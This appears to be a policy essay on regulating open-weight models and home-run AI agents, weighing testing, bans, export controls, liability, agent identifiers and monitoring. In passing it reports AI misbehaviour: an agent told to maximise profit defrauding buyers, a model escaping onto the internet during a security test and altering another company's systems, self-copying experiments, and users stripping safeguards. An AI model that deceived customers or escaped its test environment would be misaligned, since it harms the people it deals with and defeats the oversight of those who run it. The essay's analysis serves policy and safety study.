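The ban makes more sense if it applies to the model inside the agent. Operators couldn't assemble an agent capable of escaping human control if nobody had built or published a model good enough to run it. That would address the danger Cohen and colleagues have in mind, but it wouldn't stop fraudsters from using a small model to write persuasive emails about goods that don't exist.

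### Testing before release

Compulsory testing is a milder alternative. Amodei proposed it in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, partly because nobody can withdraw weights after release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, which come from a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. He spoke well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities.

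Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open models are dangerous, so he doesn't ask anyone to assume they are. This is a reasonable answer to people who call the risks speculative. But his exemption for less capable models might well cover the model in the home agent.

The executive order behind the US government's voluntary review of new models rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for them, as Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) noted. On August 4, officials told leading AI companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026).

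Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, said the White House review covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped, but by then people could already have downloaded them. These details come from unnamed sources, and the framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

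In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues against leaving open-weight models out of the review. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to let its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, skip the tests just because Meta planned to publish its weights.

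Exempting open models from government testing is backwards, because publishing a model makes any mistake in it permanent. The best defence of the exemption is that open models trail closed ones by several months, so the government will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities first. Those tests give it some warning about what open models will soon be able to do, but they don't reveal the faults of a particular open model, such as a tendency to lie for money.

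### What a test can establish if users can remove the safeguards

Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that users can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and easily, and MacCarthy accepts that this sometimes takes only minutes. He describes a demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI, whose research director asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. So even if a model refuses such questions in a test, the result is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with it.

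Testers can avoid this problem by removing the safeguards themselves and measuring what the model can then do. OpenAI did so in August 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. If a model can't help build a weapon even then, it matters much less whether users can remove its safeguards.

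That kind of result can go out of date. Someone may find a better way to fine-tune the model or connect it to better tools, and the developer can't withdraw the model by then. Developers can make this less likely by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Experiments in 2025 found that models trained this way resisted later tampering much better than models trained only to refuse, although users could still supply the missing information.

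Tests of ordinary behaviour are more useful for preventing accidents, because a careless operator has no particular reason to alter the model. A developer could run something like Vending-Bench with the instruction "make as much money as you can" and count how often the model lies to customers. If it lied in a third of the runs, the developer would have a fault to fix before release.

A clean result would be less conclusive. Suppose the developer ran the test 300 times and saw no fraud. If the true rate of fraud were 1%, the chance of a clean result would be

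$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so a rate of nearly 1% would still be plausible. If 100,000 people then ran the agent, up to about 1,000 of them might find that it had defrauded someone. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does in real life, which is the assumption Cohen doubts.

MacCarthy points out that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new models. He concludes that removable safeguards are still worth requiring. That seems right, especially for careless operators. But the comparison makes open and closed models look more alike than they are, because a company that sells access to a closed model can notice suspicious fine-tuning and cut off the customer.

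### Developers and copies that the rules don't reach

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and American law can't compel them to test anything they publish from China. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too. Uren expects the Chinese government to grow uncomfortable with companies publishing ever more powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

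MacCarthy would make access to the American market conditional on safety testing for every model, foreign or domestic. This might persuade a Chinese company that wants American customers, but it would have less effect on one that gives its weights away to gain users and influence, because people can run downloaded weights without buying anything from the developer.

New rules would also come too late for models that people already have. If the US had required tests from January 2027, the home operator could have used a model published in 2026. Old models should become less useful for hacking as companies repair the weaknesses those models can find. But a model that can deceive a buyer today will probably still be able to in five years, because a software update can't make people harder to deceive.

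Thresholds based on computing power also leave out small models, as the one in SB 1047 would have. Distillation makes these thresholds an even less reliable guide to a model's ability. Amodei describes distillation as much more efficient than training from scratch, so a developer can reach a given level of ability with far less computing power.

A legislature could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover many universities and start-ups. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes judging agents by how autonomously they operate instead of how much computing power was used to train them. Autonomy is a better guide to the risk from the home agent. But with open weights, the operator decides how long an agent runs unsupervised, so a rule based on autonomy would have to govern use as well as development.

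### Bans and export controls

MacCarthy argues that compulsory testing needs a ban on models that fail. The usual objection is that criminals abroad would download the banned weights anyway. He replies that countries ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people disobey, and that people who want the weights mostly rely on businesses that American law can reach, such as Hugging Face and cloud companies.

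His reply is fairly strong for the largest models, because most users have to rent machines to run them and the rental company could refuse. It is weaker for Muse Glimmer, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Even so, a ban could influence careless operators, who probably take whatever model a popular site recommends. It would do much less to stop someone planning a crime.

Export controls have a similar limit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models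 off for all customers.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy in Focus, 2026) recounts that the government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. The episode shows how blunt such an order can be, but also that the government can cut off everyone's access to a closed model with one letter. It could not do this with a model that people have already downloaded.

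An earlier American rule, issued in January 2025, controlled the export of weights but exempted any that a developer had published. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

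Chip controls could slow the training of future Chinese models, which is the main reason Amodei supports them. They would not affect the gaming card the home operator already owns.

Amodei objects that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would miss the bad actors. His objection also weakens the case for use-based law. Rules on deployment work best against businesses with a known address, and those businesses are the least likely to run an unsupervised agent that defrauds strangers.

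The two cases aren't quite the same, though. A ban on business use would penalize companies that had done nothing harmful, while a fraud law penalizes fraudsters when the police find them. The home operator also isn't a bad actor in Amodei's sense. They never meant to cheat anyone, and might well follow a simple rule about supervising agents if they had heard of it.

### Does free-speech law protect publication?

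The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone publishes. If publishing a model's weights counts as speech, a rule requiring a license to release them could fail in court. Laws against fraud don't have this problem, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.

The argument that the First Amendment protects model weights goes back to the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who needed the government's permission to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning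 Model Weights*, notes that the ruling has no legal force but has influenced other courts.

Several writers would extend this protection to AI. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive what AI models write. He also thinks the Constitution protects a developer's choices about training data and safeguards, much as it protects an editor's decisions.

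Rozenshtein disagrees about weights. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert can't read billions of numbers and learn what they mean. Weights mainly control what a machine does. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights to protest AI regulation or when a restriction stops people from using a model at all.

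In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, though it probably does protect the code that developers write to train them. They favour restricting dangerous models, but they advise legislators to assume courts will give AI strong protection. On that assumption, a licensing law should have clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and the government should have to justify each refusal. They also think Congress would have to pass such a law, since existing statutes don't give agencies enough authority.

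The outcome of a free-speech challenge might depend on what the safety test measures. If a court found the test unrelated to the content of speech, the government would need to show only that the rule substantially served an important interest. A test for instructions on making biological weapons concerns content, so the government would probably have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

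Mark and Scher think the government could meet even that standard for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher worry, however, that courts might find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract. The home agent's fraud would be an even weaker reason to block publication, because the government can punish fraud directly.

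The law on whether model weights are speech remains unsettled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

Even if the government won in court, that might not stop a model's weights from spreading. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An order against publishing weights would become just as pointless once someone posted a copy elsewhere.

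### What would these rules cost?

One advantage of rules on models is that they require nothing of ordinary users. Ball and Ramakrishnan note in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that use-based rules can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often much more so. One laboratory can test a model once, while a use-based rule might require thousands of businesses to each assess it.

How much the rules harm competition depends on how many models they keep off the internet. An essay in Just Security points out that most universities, start-ups and public-interest organizations will never be able to train a leading model. It warns that many of them would build on Chinese models if the US shut down its own open-weight development. The US would then lose influence without making dangerous weights much harder to get.

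Researchers would lose access too. Fudan University and Palisade Research used open-weight models in their experiments on self-copying AI, so some of the best evidence about that danger came from the kind of model a strict rule might withhold. Cohen compares publishing a dangerous model to releasing a pathogen into the wild so that people can study it. He would rather researchers studied such models in a contained setting. That could work for a few approved laboratories, but independent researchers would have to ask permission, possibly from the company whose model they wanted to criticize.

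Defenders against cyberattacks have a similar complaint. Closed services blocked Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Uren reports that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model Hugging Face used instead, did in hours what would usually take days and kept the company's sensitive data in-house. Anthropic and OpenAI now give vetted security firms access to advanced models, which reduces the problem, but a company under attack may not have time to get approval.

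Attackers can use the same models, and the benefit to defenders is probably much smaller in biology, for the reason Amodei gave.

### How the rules compare

The running example in this table is the home agent's fraud. The table includes punishment after the harm for comparison.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | When it acts | Would it have changed the running example? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
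| Ban on building capable long-term planning agents | Developers and suppliers of computing power | Before training | Probably not, because the model is too weak | Loses useful agents along with dangerous ones |
| Compulsory testing, with publication allowed afterwards | Developers | Before release | Possibly, if it covered small models and the developer fixed a tendency to cheat | Delay and expense, especially for small developers |
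| Ban on publishing models that fail a test | Developers and download sites | Before release | Possibly, if it covered small models and the operator had no easy substitute | Less open research, and more power for closed-model companies |
| Ban on businesses using Chinese models | Law-abiding companies | When a company chooses a model | No | Higher prices and less competition |
| Export controls on weights | Domestic developers and hosting companies | Before weights or access go abroad | No, if the operator used a domestic or already published model | Lost foreign users and influence |
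| Export controls on chips | Chip makers and cloud companies | Before training | No, because a gaming card is enough | Lost sales |
| Punishment for harmful use | Operators whom the authorities can find | After the harm | Only if the operator foresaw the risk and expected to be caught | Victims bear the losses that operators can't repay |

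## What changes could make use-based law reach locally run agents?

The person who told a home agent to make as much money as it could had no duty to supervise it, and the police might never learn who that person was. Legislators could create that duty and make operators easier to trace. They could also ban tools built for abuse, put duties on the companies an agent depends on, and protect the people and systems it might attack. Most of these changes would leave developers free to train and publish general-purpose models, which is what open-source advocates want.

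### Making operators answer for their agents

Strict liability would make operators liable for harm their agents cause even if they had been careful. It would do little for the buyers the home agent defrauded, because they already have good claims for breach of contract. If the agent had also broken into a shop's customer database, the shop would gain more, because it would no longer have to prove that the operator was careless. But strict liability wouldn't help victims when the operator can't pay or is never found.

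Compulsory insurance would give operators a reason to take precautions even if they couldn't pay for the harm their agents cause. In the invented example of the $1,000 precaution, a fairly priced policy would cost $40,000 without limits on the agent and $4,000 with them, so an operator could save $36,000 in premiums by spending $1,000 on limits. An operator who owns only $50,000 would save just as much, because the insurer would have to cover the full $2,000,000.

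The insurer would need to know how the operator had set up the agent, though. Insurers have little claims history for home agents, and an operator could remove the spending cap the day after buying the policy. A bigger problem is that operators who expect not to be caught might not buy insurance. Compulsory motor insurance works because cars carry number plates, which police can check against a database. Some drivers still go uninsured, so British insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund could repay the home agent's buyers even if nobody identified the operator. But honest operators would pay for it through their premiums, and if only one operator in ten had insurance, each policy would have to cover the losses from ten agents.

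Legislators could also make it an offence to leave a dangerous agent unsupervised. English law treats dogs similarly, since an owner whose dog is dangerously out of control commits an offence even without intending harm. The new offence might apply to anyone who lets an agent take strangers' money with no cap and no human checks. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the operator knew about a fraud. Current criminal law gives operators a reason not to look at what their agents are doing, whereas this offence would punish them for failing to supervise.

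Modest penalties would also become more useful, because the authorities could act against operators whose agents hadn't yet hurt anyone. Suppose they catch one unsupervised operator in twenty, and supervision costs $1,000. A penalty equivalent to losing $F$ makes supervision worthwhile if

$$0.05 \times F > \$1{,}000$$

so anything above $20,000 is enough. If the penalty applied only after the agent caused harm, the same operator would have to stand to lose about $1.1 million.

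Catching one in twenty is optimistic, however, because the authorities can't see what people run at home and have no reason to investigate an agent that hasn't yet hurt anyone. "Unsupervised" is also hard to define. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an "oversight layer", software that flags an agent's risky actions so that a person can step in. This software can record each approval, which would help a court, but an operator who clicks "approve" 300 times without reading anything isn't really supervising. A narrower rule, such as requiring a person to approve the first payment from each new buyer, would be easier to apply. Careless operators might well follow it if free agent programs required that approval by default.

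### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running agent a unique identifier, like a number plate, which it would show to the services it uses. The identifier could link to information such as past complaints about the agent or which agent created it, and a digital signature would make the identifier hard to forge.

An identifier alone isn't enough to identify an agent's operator. Someone also has to verify who the operator is and link that person to the agent, a process that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls identity binding. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only when needed for a purpose such as a legal case, much as internet providers do with customer records.

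Identifiers would help most with linking complaints. If every report about the home agent carried the same identifier, and police forces shared the reports, any one force could see that its one or two small losses were part of a $50,000 fraud, and could ask the intermediary for a name. Chan and colleagues describe a fairly modest benefit in their own example of agents that make scam phone calls, where identifiers might only save investigators time compared with tracing internet addresses.

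An operator who wants to stay anonymous has no obvious reason to give an agent an identifier. A careless operator might do so without noticing if the agent program requested one automatically. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the details of self-run agents to later work, but it suggests copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites. A Let's Encrypt certificate shows that someone controls a web address, but not who they are. Similarly, an automatic identifier for agents would link the 200 complaints, but the police could learn the operator's name only if somebody had checked it. A determined fraudster would use a stolen identity or borrow someone else's identifier.

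*AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype that keeps records of AI systems that do scientific research. Each record lists the system's underlying model and its human operator, and a journal could ask for one when it receives a manuscript. If GitHub had required something similar, Shambaugh might have known whom to contact after an agent published an attack on him. But the agent's operator took steps to stay anonymous and could have entered a false name unless GitHub checked it.

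*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent without an identifier by putting a distinctive marker in material it handles. The company supplying the model can then search its records for the marker and find the customer. The method detected agents almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade it, and a version based on meaning instead of exact words still worked when people tried to evade it. Neither version would work on the home agent, because no company has a record of what passed through the model. If hosted agents become easy to trace, people with something to hide will have more reason to run theirs at home.

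### Can services turn away agents without identifiers?

Operators who wanted to stay anonymous would still have to identify their agents if banks, marketplaces and email providers refused to deal with unidentified ones. Chan and colleagues think governments could require identifiers for large financial transactions and other services could limit how much an agent does without one. They would still let unidentified agents use services and recommend only limited experiments for now.

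A service has to recognize unidentified agents to refuse them. An agent that operates a web browser can look much like a person, and the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs are unreliable. Suppose a marketplace has a million users, of whom 10,000 are unidentified agents. A detector that catches 90% of the agents but wrongly flags 2% of the people would block 9,000 agents and 19,800 people.

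An EU labelling rule might help a little. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers of generative AI systems already on the market in August had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to their output. But people who run their own models may be able to remove the marks, and the marks don't reveal who is using the system.

Services could instead reward agents for identifying themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes separate "agent channels", which could be faster than the ordinary website and have looser limits. These channels were attractive in early 2025, when agents were bad at using websites designed for people, but the paper warned that the opportunity might not last. Muse Glimmer now completes most of the ordinary desktop tasks in Meta's tests, so its operator has less need for an agent channel.

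A service could also require proof of identity from everyone, human or not, which would make a special identifier for agents less necessary. Requiring it of sellers is reasonable because they take other people's money. It would do more harm on email services and public forums, where whistleblowers and people with violent former partners may depend on anonymity.

Even a perfect identifier doesn't show that an agent is misbehaving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature. For now, the home agent's first victim would probably still have to notice the fraud without help.

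### Banning tools built for abuse

In 2026 the UK and the EU banned certain AI image tools as well as the images people make with them. Making sexual images of children was already illegal in the UK, with or without AI. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. As of August 2026, the offence was not yet in force.

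The UK government gives its reasons in *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Offenders fine-tune ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to other offenders. Although the images were illegal, the fine-tuned models were not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It also found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

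Prosecuting people for each image leaves the model in circulation, and it can produce any number of further images. Under the new offence, police can charge someone who sells a model but never makes an image with it. They can also act when they find the model on a laptop, before its owner has used it.

The EU's ban on "nudification" tools, which make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply on December 2, 2026. It also covers AI-generated child abuse material. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content "after the harm is done" was "not nearly enough". *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because the people who make the images are often hard to identify, and victims may not learn that an image exists until it has spread.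 The home agent's victims face similar problems.

The ban had little visible effect on its first day. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. In a test using a realistic AI-generated picture of a person, none of ten sites rejected the picture, and six showed a nude version for free. The picture showed no real person, so the test doesn't prove the sites broke the law. But their main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

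According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), only one site, which came under Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The Austrian politician Lena Schilling compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too little time to judge a ban. Still, these sites advertise and attracted 38 million visits in October, and an agent run at home would be much harder to find.

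### Do tool bans carry over to general models?

A ban on a tool is easiest to justify when the tool has almost no lawful use. The UK offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool for, and the government says it "will not criminalise AI developers". If Anderegg had lived in England, keeping an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion would probably not have been an offence under the new law, although making the images would still have been illegal.

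English law already has a similar offence in the Fraud Act 2006, which punishes people who possess, make or supply articles for use in fraud, including computer programs and data. It could apply to someone who fine-tuned a model to run scams. But the home operator used a general model, a free agent program and an instruction that any sales manager might give. Nobody designed any of these for fraud, and the operator didn't intend to use them for it.

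The EU's ban does more to address general models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids providers from marketing a system intended for making the banned images. It also forbids them from marketing a general system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable safety measures. These can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Users break the ban only if they mean to make the images, and the preamble explicitly excludes accidental generation.

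If the EU wrote the same rule for fraud, the home operator would not be liable, because they never meant to defraud anyone. The developer might be, because it can foresee that an agent told to make as much money as it can will sometimes cheat, and it can test how often that happens. So the part of the EU's approach that carries over to general models is in effect a rule on release, which is what open-source advocates wanted to avoid. A developer that published only the weights might argue that it did not supply a "system".

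Before the EU adopted the ban, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that it might make careful open-source providers liable for other people's misuse. The final text partly addresses this concern. If someone gets round a safeguard, the provider's duties depend on how it released the system, including whether it was open-source. Under the preamble, providers should also consider how users might get round safeguards "without significant technical modification", which may exclude fine-tuning. People can sometimes strip a model's safeguards in minutes, so courts may have to decide whether doing so is a significant modification.

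### Hosts and other intermediaries

The nudification sites rely on companies that are much easier to find than the sites' owners. Mantzarlis reports that these companies include Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools off their services.

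Shultz and colleagues would give app stores, hosts, payment firms and domain registrars a legal duty to take reasonable care that they aren't helping such sites. They suggest backing this duty with British-style "failure to prevent" liability. Under British bribery law, for example, a company can commit an offence if an employee pays a bribe for its benefit and it had no adequate procedures to prevent it. These duties would have to cover small companies too, because most of the images are on small sites, often based abroad, and the EU's strictest platform rules apply only to the largest services.

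Sites that host weights could remove models built for crime. The UK Act encourages this, because a host commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes it promptly on finding out. Removal would mostly affect casual users, and it wouldn't have stopped the home agent, which ran on an ordinary model. Hosts may also delete too much. Security researchers have good reasons to study models without safeguards, but a host will usually delete useful models along with bad ones, because it risks prosecution only for keeping the bad ones.

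Checks on payments and accounts would probably have done more to prevent the home agent's fraud. A marketplace that held each buyer's money until the goods arrived could have prevented it without knowing that an AI was involved. American marketplaces must verify anyone who makes at least 200 sales a year worth a total of $5,000 or more. The home agent would have reached 200 sales only with its last victim, and only if it had made every sale on one site. British payment firms must refund many victims of payment scams and split the cost between the sender's firm and the recipient's, which gives the recipient's bank a reason to check its customers. That scheme doesn't cover cryptocurrency payments. Rules that make cloud companies identify people who rent computing power would miss the home agent, because its operator rents none. Account checks also shut out some honest people who lack the right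 documents.

### Protecting the targets

Protecting potential targets is useful even if the agent's operator is anonymous or lives abroad. Howard, who proposed securing sensitive infrastructure, expects advanced AI to help identify what needs protecting. He argues that if AI can't identify a piece of infrastructure as dangerous, it can't use it to cause harm either. That may be true, but an attacker's AI might find a weakness before the defenders do, and finding a weakness is often much easier than repairing it.

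Narayanan and Kapoor develop a broader version of this idea in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and want policy to focus on resilience, which means limiting harm when it happens and recovering from it. They think most defences against misuse belong outside the model. For example, email providers can scan for phishing messages and browsers can block fake websites, whichever model wrote the text. They also argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a failure at one of them could affect everyone.

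Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in a few expensive models and later become cheap and widespread. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to strengthen defences. For cyberattacks, the lag of open-weight models suggests a buffer of roughly four to seven months, and probably a longer one for the smaller models that fit on a home computer.

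Against the home agent, the useful defences would be filters that catch fraudulent messages and payment rules that protect buyers. The main drawback is that potential victims have to pay for their own protection, and a corner shop may not be able to afford the security that a bank can. Such measures are also barely use-based regulation, since the duties fall on people who may not be using AI at all.

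### Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

In the July 2026 letter that Microsoft published, the signatories claim that open models "broaden defensive capability". Howard argued more simply in 2023 that most people aren't trying to hurt anyone, so if everyone has powerful AI, defenders will have most of it. But outnumbering attackers matters less if a single attacker can do enormous damage, and people can't always put a defence in place as quickly as an attacker can strike.

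Evidence from 2026 shows that open-weight models can help both cyber defenders and attackers. One helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in, while another turned Firefox's published security fixes into cheap attacks. These cases involve only one company and one browser, so they don't establish which side benefits more overall.

The Firefox result does show why timing matters. Suppose users receive a security fix 14 days after the browser's makers publish it, and a human expert needs 30 days to turn the published fix into an attack. Users who install the fix when it arrives are safe, but if AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, they are exposed for 13 days. The browser's makers can use the same AI to find flaws earlier and write fixes faster, but that doesn't shorten the 14 days users wait for a published fix. Open models should therefore help defenders most where updates are quick and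 automatic. Hospital equipment that gets an update every few years is exposed for much longer.

Amodei's counterexample to the letter is biology, where he fears defence would be far slower than attack. In his statement for Anthropic, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, and worries that an attacker might need only widely available materials. He presents this as a worry that testing before release should investigate, not as an established fact. If he is right about the materials, Howard's plan to secure DNA printers would be less effective, because attackers could do without the printers. Wide access may well help defenders more than attackers for web browsers, but with a buffer of only months, it probably would not for pandemics.

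### Policing personal computers

The most direct way to reach all home agents would be to monitor the computers they run on. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who studied how governments could use computer chips to verify compliance with rules on training large models. Shavit wrote that enforcing such rules on individuals' own computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Monitoring how people use a model would be even more intrusive than monitoring whether they train one.

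A search limited to particular files would intrude less, but it wouldn't find the home agent. The UK's Crime and Policing Act lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect them of carrying child abuse images. According to the government's factsheet, a scan takes about 15 seconds and looks only for files already in a police database. Those files are illegal to own, so a match is strong evidence of a crime. A match for Muse Glimmer would show only that someone had downloaded a lawful program, not what they had told it to do.

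Monitoring software could detect the home agent's fraud only by reading the agent's messages as it sent them. It would also have to read the messages sent by every honest person's similar agent, and governments or hackers could misuse that access. That is far too much intrusion and risk for catching a $50,000 fraud, especially since police can already search a computer with a warrant once they have a suspect. The case for monitoring would be stronger if home agents could cause mass deaths, but restricting the release of the few models capable of that would intrude on far fewer people.
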